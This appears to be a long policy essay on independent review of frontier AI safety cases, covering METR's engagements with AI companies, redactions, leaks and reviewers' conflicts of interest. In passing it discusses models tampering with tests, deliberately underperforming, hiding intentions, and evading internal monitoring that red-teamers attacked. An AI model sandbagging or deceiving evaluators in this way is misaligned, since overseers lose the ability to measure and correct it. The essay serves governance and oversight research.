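A company looking for a reviewer cannot rely on a licence or qualification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that accreditation is at an early stage. It also believes that few people combine technical knowledge of AI with expertise in subjects such as biosecurity. The Forum's members have an interest in how much outside review they face, but METR has had similar trouble finding people.

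### How much reviewing they can do

METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow to many times its size but could not find enough suitable people.

Those 35 people do much more than review safety cases. In the first half of the year, they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, in addition to working on the pilot at four companies.

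The DeepMind review gives a rough idea of the work involved in a single case. It took six people one day a week for 13 weeks, which is 78 working days, or about four months of one person's time. A company would need about four full-time reviewers to do that much work in the 30 days Anthropic allows for comments, and about eight to do it in Anthropic's 14-day wait, which contains ten working days. Even that might not be enough, because reviewers need time to read separately and then discuss their findings.

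The total amount of work is less daunting. If four companies each produced one safety case every three months, the reviews would take

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 person-months a year,

or a little over five full-time staff. This covers one round of comments on each document. Reviewers who reran tests, attacked the monitors or examined every important new internal model would need several times as many people. But an industry that spends so much on AI could easily afford them. The harder problem is to have the right people free at short notice when a company wants to start using a model.

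Some of the DeepMind reviewers had never worked on a safety case before. For new teams, they recommend background reading, a workshop with an expert and practice on a small case that another team has already reviewed. Training reviewers this way should be much quicker than waiting for people who already have both kinds of experience.

### Is the science too young?

Many people doubt that anyone, however well trained, can certify an AI safety case yet. One reason is that the evidence is getting harder to interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says tampering by models is already a significant challenge for tests of how they tend to behave.

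Small doubts also add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

If a reviewer were 95% confident in each of an argument's seven parts, their confidence in the whole would be only 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70. A full safety case has many more parts, and some of them involve predictions about what people or models will do. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and must all hold, so a case with several separate lines of defence could do better. Still, 95% confidence in all seven parts together would require about 99.3% confidence in each, and it is hard to imagine anyone being that sure that a capable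 model has not hidden its intentions.

Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have standards for how much assurance is enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI developers have none and must decide for themselves. Other industries also lack a settled way to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 proposed methods, all of which could give implausible results.

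These are good reasons not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof of safety, but much weaker reasons to go without review. A reviewer has to be confident in every essential part of a case to certify it, but needs to find only one broken part to show that the argument fails. The DeepMind team found several broken parts without access to the model or any confidential evidence.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The York specialists reply that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risks throughout development. They agree that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Reviewers who try to break the argument should make it harder for a company to pass off such a case as sound.

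However, reviewers could also make themselves useless by rejecting everything. The DeepMind team noted that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure rates of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing an opaque AI model from the outside. No current safety case for a frontier model is likely to meet that standard, and if reviewers reject every case for that reason, executives will learn to ignore them.

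Reviewers would help by separating the faults a company can fix now from those nobody yet knows how to fix. Within days, DeepMind could probably define severe harm and say who would use the model. Better awareness tests might take months. Ruling out deliberate underperformance is still a research problem, and the people deciding whether to use the model need to know they are accepting that risk.

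### Panels that mix the two

The DeepMind review shows that a mixed panel can work, but the conditions were easy. The team examined a published paper almost a year after it came out, the company set no deadline, and no decision depended on the result. Panels that deliberately combine evaluation specialists and safety engineers still seem to be only a proposal for live decisions about internal use. Barrett and colleagues call for "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, and the York specialists want the two communities to work together more closely. Homewood and colleagues similarly suggest pairing accountants with AI experts, but their proposal concerns compliance with a company's policy.

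How a panel divides its work matters, as does who sits on it. If the evaluation specialist checks only the tests and the safety engineer checks only the argument, each may assume that the other has checked whether the tests support the argument. Two members of the DeepMind team avoided this by each examining one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work.

A panel reviewing M could do the same. The safety engineer might ask whether M could do serious damage with a single change that a tired colleague approves. The evaluation specialist could then check whether M had the chance to make such a change in any of the company's tests.

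## Giving outside reviewers confidential evidence

A mixed panel could find many weaknesses in M's safety case just by reading it. But the panel would need test records, permission settings and perhaps access to M itself to learn what M could change during the company's tests. Companies rarely make these public, so they have to share them privately and agree with the reviewers on what can be disclosed to others.

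METR has worked under several agreements of this kind since 2025. They differ in what METR could see, what the company could remove from the findings and whether the company could stop publication.

### From the public report to the company's offices

At the lowest level of access, reviewers see only public material. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case on scheming worked this way. Reviewers with this access have no confidential information for the company to redact, and they normally don't need permission to publish. But the team had to guess at basic facts, such as whether all of Google would use the model.

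At the next level, reviewers see the unredacted report. Jurkovic and colleagues had only that report when they reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. For the earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the unredacted text along with other materials and discussed the redactions in its review (METR, 2026).

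A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know about it may soften their drafts. The public also might never hear of a review that the company blocked. Published reviews are therefore weak evidence of how much difference a veto makes.

A company can also answer reviewers' questions. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the internal criticism of it, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and whether any employee had reported a breach of policy. Anthropic responded on all five, but METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

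Anthropic advertised on Slack for employees who knew the subject and would volunteer to be interviewed by METR, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. This made it harder for Anthropic to choose whom METR interviewed, though it led to only one interview in time.

METR published the assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but could not publish the answers. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication. METR's informal understanding was that this review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. That understanding would have given METR little protection if it had reached a conclusion Anthropic disliked.

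For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR could also test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It sent the draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response.

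The terms limited what readers could learn. Companies could leave the exercise silently, so readers cannot rule out that a fifth one took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was subjective, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which makes its report less useful to anyone who wants to know whose internal use is the most dangerous.

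METR assessed each company as a whole, so it can repeat the exercise on a schedule rather than wait for a model's release, which suits internal use well. METR expected that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

Companies have also let METR examine particular events and safeguards. In August 2026, METR reported on an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* lists more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work as evidence. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions METR noted. METR's *Updates* says that in October, a METR employee and an employee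 of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

The table compares METR's terms in these engagements with those of two later arrangements at Anthropic.

| Work | What METR could see | Company's control over publication | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview | Review of the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Whether it thought they were justified |
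| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | No right of approval, but each company could redact its own facts or leave | That they existed, if METR judged them highly relevant |
| Incident at OpenAI, August 2026 | Messages, files and agents' transcripts | Could redact non-public information | Whether they were important to its conclusions |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal version of the Risk Report | Could veto the review or redact any part | That there were none |
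| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | No veto, but could require redactions in agreed categories | METR's own principles call for disclosing whether they affect its findings |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had made any, and whether findings depended on them |

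### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement on October 15, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices on its equipment. They may publish what they find, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only for predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides whether a particular fact belongs to one.

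If the team concluded that M was too dangerous for internal use, Anthropic could not stop METR from saying so, but it might be able to remove the description of M's training that explained why. How much the public learns will depend on how narrow the categories are and how fairly Anthropic applies them. Letting an outside arbitrator settle disputes would strengthen the promise.

Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need this kind of access. It points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, when staff may already have been using earlier versions for a long time. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert.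 An outsider who can only send the model prompts will learn little about these procedures.

Apollo is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the idea. But the argument fits what happened with Mythos Preview, since nearly all the significant incidents in Anthropic's internal use involved early versions. An embedded reviewer could have heard about them within days.

Reviewers need sound methods as well as access. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results difficult to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Solaiman also warned that a weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one. M's reviewers would therefore need to test M with the same tools that staff give it.

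Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. METR has similar access but less authority, because bank examiners work for regulators with legal powers and METR is there by invitation. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

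### Measuring the speed of research at Anthropic

METR's most detailed work inside the company began two months before that announcement. From August 12 to October 29, its staff studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI was contributing. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

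Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. The dates when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff were especially useful, because they let METR put models the company never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. Nobody outside the company could have done this without those dates.

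The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and since October 2025.

| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the scores | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
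| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The confidence interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty, because it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave quite different results, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

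Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later jump look too large. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

METR's overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding more simply, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Readers might assume that open-ended research had sped up just as much, which METR did not establish.

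METR also tried to work out the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. In late 2025, it thought, factors other than AI probably played a large part, but by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then without AI's contribution progress would be running at

2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

times the old rate. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it.

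In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days and still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. A reviewer with access to staff still has to know which of their answers are relevant to the question.

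An estimate of about two is right at Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, though she did not present this as a team finding.

### What readers have to take on trust

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, not just the predefined categories in the embedded arrangement. The same terms applied to METR's companion review of the August Risk Report, published on the same day.

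METR did have some protection. Under the principles it had set out in October for its risk assessments, it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

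Readers can examine METR's analysis of the benchmark scores, but it is compatible with anything from a slight speed-up to almost a tripling. METR's judgement of about a doubling also rests on evidence that readers cannot see. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

So readers must trust METR's judgement on a difficult scientific question as well as its honesty. They must also trust that the company's records and staff gave METR a fair picture. METR acknowledged, in words quoted by Brinsa, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

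Readers lose the most from redaction on the question of whether research will accelerate further. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent it, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one, which may be right. But a sceptic who thinks a shortage of computing power will soon slow research cannot find out whether METR considered that objection properly.

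Redactions interfere less with decisions made inside the company. Anthropic can let its executives and directors read everything, so they could use METR's full findings to decide whether M should work on AI research. But the public would find it hard to judge whether they had decided well.

### Why companies keep evidence secret

Some information in a safety case could help someone do harm. If M's reviewers find a weakness in the monitoring, publishing the details before staff fix it would help an attacker, and might also help a future model trained on the published text. In the pilot review, METR suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies from its training data. These risks are a good reason to hide the details of a weakness, but not to hide that reviewers found one or how long staff took to fix it.

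Companies also have trade secrets. Anthropic, for example, considers information about compute and training commercially sensitive. A company that spent heavily on a training method has a legitimate interest in keeping it from competitors. But almost any embarrassing fact about an AI company is commercially sensitive in some sense, so reviewers should ask for a more specific reason for withholding evidence.

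For the November assessment, Anthropic said it wanted to redact information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. There is a serious safety argument for them, because if AI-driven research is becoming dangerously fast, publishing how to do it could make the problem worse. But a company that cared only about its lead would make the same redactions. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, whereas in the pilot it had agreed that the redactions were justified.

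A company may also have legal duties to protect the privacy of customers whose conversations appear in its logs, honour contracts with suppliers or control the release of information that could move its share price. Governments restrict access to some models as well. These constraints can justify withholding a document from the public, but they often allow a reviewer to read it under a confidentiality agreement.

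### The case for public evidence

Cotra thinks that getting the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. Writing those standards requires a common understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well their measures work. A series of private judgements by trusted evaluators would not provide that understanding.

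Suppose one evaluator approves M's monitor because it catches 90% of planted attacks, while another evaluator, who requires 99%, rejects a similar monitor at a different company. If both publish only their verdicts, nobody can see that they disagree about the standard. The two companies may conclude that the first evaluator is easier to work with.

Cotra thinks companies would benefit from seeing each other's evidence. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so their researchers mostly learn about each other's safety work from public papers and reports. These rarely include enough detail for another company to copy a technique and test whether it works on its own models.

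Publication would also bring in scientists who work for no AI company. Like everyone else, they would suffer in a catastrophe, but they have much less to gain from faster progress than company employees do. Cotra expects that standards written with their help would strike a very different balance between safety and speed. Outsiders could also use the published evidence to judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

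Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Still, Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as Cotra can. The redactions in the November assessment made this impossible for its readers.

Cotra and Anthropic both expect competitors to read these reports. Cotra wants competitors to copy better safeguards, while Anthropic does not want them to copy methods that speed up research. Both aims are reasonable, and reports could serve both. A company could usually publish how many of M's sessions it monitors, how many incidents it has had and how quickly staff responded, while keeping M's training methods secret. This was harder in the November assessment, which was about the speed of research, because the best evidence was also the most useful to competitors.

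### Reviewers can leak too

Each reviewer who receives confidential evidence is another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year that it considered near misses.

In March, attackers found an application that a researcher had put online with a faulty login, and stole a key that gave them access to publicly available models through METR's account. Over three weeks they used up about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models so heavily and because there was no bill. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the attackers could not get any this way.

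In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made some unpublished data reachable through a public website. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly included outputs from private models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or seen any non-public data.

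The May incident is the more worrying one for companies that share secrets, even though nothing seems to have been stolen. METR had rules for separating sensitive data, but they failed because of an ordinary filing mistake. It has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications onto separate systems and increased its monitoring. METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it can afford to do more. A university team or a small consultancy would struggle to match that.

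The risk grows with the number of reviewers. Suppose that each organisation has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and that a company shares the same secrets with five of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096,

or almost 10%. The 2% is invented, but it helps explain why a company might prefer a few reviewers with deep access to many with a little. Embedded work also reduces the risk, because the evaluators can read confidential material on the company's own equipment without taking copies away. Companies are hardly leakproof themselves, of course.

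### Three ways to handle the secrets

One remedy is to have the reviewer assess the redactions. In the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on four points:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

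METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the text was complete. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some hidden information about differences between its models, and the final report included more detail. These steps take little effort, and every outside review of a redacted safety case could include them. But a reviewer may have to report that a missing fact is important without being able to say what it is, as METR did in November.

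Tiered clearance limits how many people see each secret. METR sorts company data into four levels, from published results to highly sensitive information such as training processes, release dates and internal incidents. It keeps the two most sensitive levels behind information barriers. On M's panel, the person testing the monitor would need its logs but probably not M's training recipe, and the safety engineer examining the argument's structure might need neither.

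Restricting access to confidential evidence leaves fewer people able to catch a mistake. At the start of the pilot, only a small team at METR could see Anthropic's materials, and it could not discuss them freely with colleagues. METR later got permission to share information about the report with the rest of its core staff. A panel reviewing M would need at least one person with clearance to see all the evidence, because a flaw might be visible only to someone who had seen both the training records and the test results.

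A confidential annex would give the full evidence to a few named readers, such as the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or a government body, while the public got a summary. This is the best remedy for a decision about internal use, because people with power over the company could see why the reviewer was worried. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic over the November assessment. Legislators could then see the evidence without it reaching competitors, if they kept it secret.

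An annex would be of little use to the scientists and rival safety teams that Cotra has in mind, at least at first. But technical secrets in AI go out of date quickly, so a company could agree in advance to publish the annex after, say, a year, except for any weaknesses it had not yet fixed. Reviewers would then know that other experts would eventually check their work.

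## Conflicts of interest and rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is approval that a reviewer would have given whether or not the safety case was sound. Even an honest reviewer may do it because they are short of time, trust the people who wrote the case or hope to be invited back. A conflict of interest, meaning a financial, career or personal stake in the verdict, makes rubber-stamping more likely. Someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell a rubber stamp from a careful approval.

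### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on how likely the reviewer was to approve a bad case. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of the odds that a safety case is sound:

odds after approval = odds before × P(approve | sound) / P(approve | unsound)

P(approve | sound) is the probability that the reviewer approves a sound case, and P(approve | unsound) is the probability that the same reviewer approves an unsound one.

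Suppose a board thinks there is an 80% chance that the safety case for coding agent M is sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. A lenient reviewer approves 95% of sound cases and 90% of unsound ones. After an approval, the odds are

4 × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 4.2,

or about 81%, so the board has learned almost nothing. A strict reviewer approves 85% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones. The odds are then

4 × 0.85 / 0.20 = 17,

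or about 94%.

These figures are invented, but they show why a company might prefer the lenient reviewer even if it has nothing to hide. The strict reviewer wrongly rejects 15% of sound cases, three times as many as the lenient one. Executives who believe that M is safe will see the strict reviewer mainly as a source of pointless delay.

A company can also make a strict reviewer's approval weaker evidence by hiding rejections. Suppose a company privately asks three strict reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, and announces only that one approved. An unsound case would get at least one approval with probability 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, and a sound case would almost always get one. If the board knew the company was doing this, an announced approval would raise its confidence that the case is sound to about 89%, instead of the 94% it would reach if the company had asked only one reviewer. A right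 to veto publication can have a similar effect.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in all five of its reviews. If one in five of Anthropic's cases were unsound, the strict reviewer would approve five in a row about 19% of the time and the lenient one about 73%, so METR's record would be almost four times as likely from the lenient reviewer. But all five conclusions may have been right, in which case the record is much weaker evidence of leniency. A count of agreements also leaves out METR's finding in May that one section did not establish its conclusion. A board can therefore learn more from a review's objections than from its verdict.

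### How Anthropic chooses reviewers

Anthropic's safety policy sets three conditions for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports:

- They need significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and must know how such tests can mislead.
- They need reputational or other incentives to be candid, rather than to write what Anthropic would like to read.
- They must have no conflicts of interest with respect to Anthropic.

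The policy sets a minimum for the last condition. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the people who do the review, nor anyone above them in the organisation's reporting chain can have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The company consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval.

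Including the reviewers' managers is a good idea, because a manager with a friend or shares at Anthropic could soften a report without having worked on it. Other parts of the policy are looser. Its example of bad incentives is a team that relies "entirely" on further work with Anthropic and its peers for its income, standing and success, so a team that depended on them for most of its success might pass. The minimum also omits close friends, former partners, recent employment and talks about a future job. "Financial interest" could mean only shares, or it could include a firm's income from selling services built on Anthropic's models.

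In October, Anthropic gave a shorter test, under which evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The test would be hard to meet in full, because an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, depends on the company operationally in at least one sense.

### Past and future jobs

AI evaluators have also written a standard for themselves. Their membership group, the AI Evaluator Forum, publishes AEF-1, which sets out the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that it leaves large gaps. AEF-1 covers evaluation staff who work for the AI company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not those who have just left the company, recently advised it for money or are discussing a job there.

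One evaluator on METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks and correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job at OpenAI.

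The job talks are the more serious problem. Former employees may like or resent their old company, but an applicant has a clear reason to please it. Having an applicant on the team was especially bad for the November study, which was so heavily redacted that readers had to take much of it on trust. The disclosure at least let them take the conflict into account.

Medicine has stricter rules. Bak-Coleman cites the journal PNAS, which treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months, and the two main American heart associations, which also count ties to the makers of competing products. The associations let people with such ties discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. A panel reviewing M could likewise let a former Anthropic engineer explain how the monitoring works but not vote on whether the safety case passes.

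A four-year ban on all former employees would exclude many of the few people who know how to do this work. A ban on job talks during a review, and for perhaps a year afterwards, would shrink the pool of qualified reviewers much less.

Ties to competitors matter for AI too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. However, a reviewer could be too harsh on a funder's rival as well as too lenient on the funder, and an overly harsh verdict can be as uninformative as a lenient one.

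### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies, and compared the idea to bank supervision. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks that the disclosure understates the problem and that accountants' rules would probably require METR to stand aside.

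Some of these ties are hard to avoid because the field is small. People who understand how a model might cheat on a safety test have often worked, studied or socialised with people at AI companies. The ties are still not harmless, and METR could go beyond disclosing them in general terms by confirming that each person on a review, and each manager above them, meets Anthropic's minimum conditions. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts and publish the result, which would be cheap and more convincing than METR's own assurance.

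METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It also publishes a conflict of interest policy and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it could not mitigate. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, several foundations and the UK AI Security Institute.

Gyges raises two objections to this picture. One is that METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. For a sense of scale, the attackers who stole a METR key in March used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks. METR needs to run a model to test it, and it would be odd to make a charity pay a company to inspect its product. But METR also uses free credits for its general research and engineering, a benefit it could lose by falling out with a company. Donors could reasonably pay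 for those credits instead.

The other objection concerns donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation that METR split off from. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

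This is weaker evidence of bias than a direct payment from Anthropic would be. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million in commitments that METR reported for the six months to August, it is about a seventh of the total, so METR could keep operating without it. Philanthropists who fund work on AI risk may also want honest results more than a higher share price. Still, METR's published policy bans donations from companies' employees but not from their investors, who can have far more to lose from a damaging review than an ordinary employee. METR could address this by reporting which of its large donors own stakes in the companies it assesses.

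Gyges also argues that an organisation with about 35 staff cannot keep track of a company with thousands of employees. That is true of watching everything Anthropic does, but much less true of commenting on a safety case every few months, which takes far fewer people. Six METR staff inside Anthropic can investigate selected questions in depth, but their silence on a subject is not evidence that they checked it.

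The last objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges ranks this as the least important, but it may be the hardest to answer. A reviewer with many friends at a company can still write a harsh report if the company cannot remove the reviewer. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships influenced which redactions it fought. Anthropic would get bad publicity if it expelled METR after promising embedded evaluation, but it could respond to criticism more quietly by answering questions slowly or inviting another reviewer next time.

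### What METR's criticisms show

METR's published work is the best reply to Gyges. In METR's review of the 2025 pilot, the evaluators rejected Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would usually gain little by pretending to be less capable. They said it might do so to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better chance to cause harm. They also got Anthropic to correct a claim about its own training. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to press these points.

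A reviewer who rubber-stamps safety cases could include minor criticism to make the approval look more credible, so findings that are damaging to the company are more informative. In November, two months after Gyges's essay, METR publicly doubted Anthropic's judgement that its July models had not crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic was close to a share sale at the time and had a lot to lose from bad news.

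This is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic on an important question. But METR still agreed that the risk was low, so it has not yet been tested in the hardest situation, where it would have to tell Anthropic publicly that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

METR also conceded after the pilot that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review. Even an impartial reviewer would have this problem.

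METR's independence depends on the terms of each piece of work as well as on its character. Four days after the November study, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. METR could have refused to approve the text, but a company that edits its evaluator's summary can change the emphasis without changing any facts. A board should give such a summary less weight than a report whose wording METR controlled.

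Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, so the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading. METR has said that it did not mean to claim it was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. But Gyges's argument does not show that METR's findings are worthless. The public has learned things from them about Anthropic's safety arguments that Anthropic had not said, or had said less clearly.

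### Accenture by the same tests

The consulting firm Accenture has different conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models, try to break their safeguards and assess their alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

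Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year from each company. By comparison, METR estimated in late 2025 that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million well in 2026. Accenture could therefore help with the shortage of reviewers in a way that METR cannot, if it can find and train the right people.

The trouble is that Accenture is also Anthropic's customer and business partner. When the two companies expanded their partnership in December 2025, Anthropic announced:

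- a joint business group built around its Claude models
- Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff
- a joint product to help companies adopt AI in software development
- a jointly funded centre for designing new services

Amodei described Accenture's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the company's largest deployment ever.

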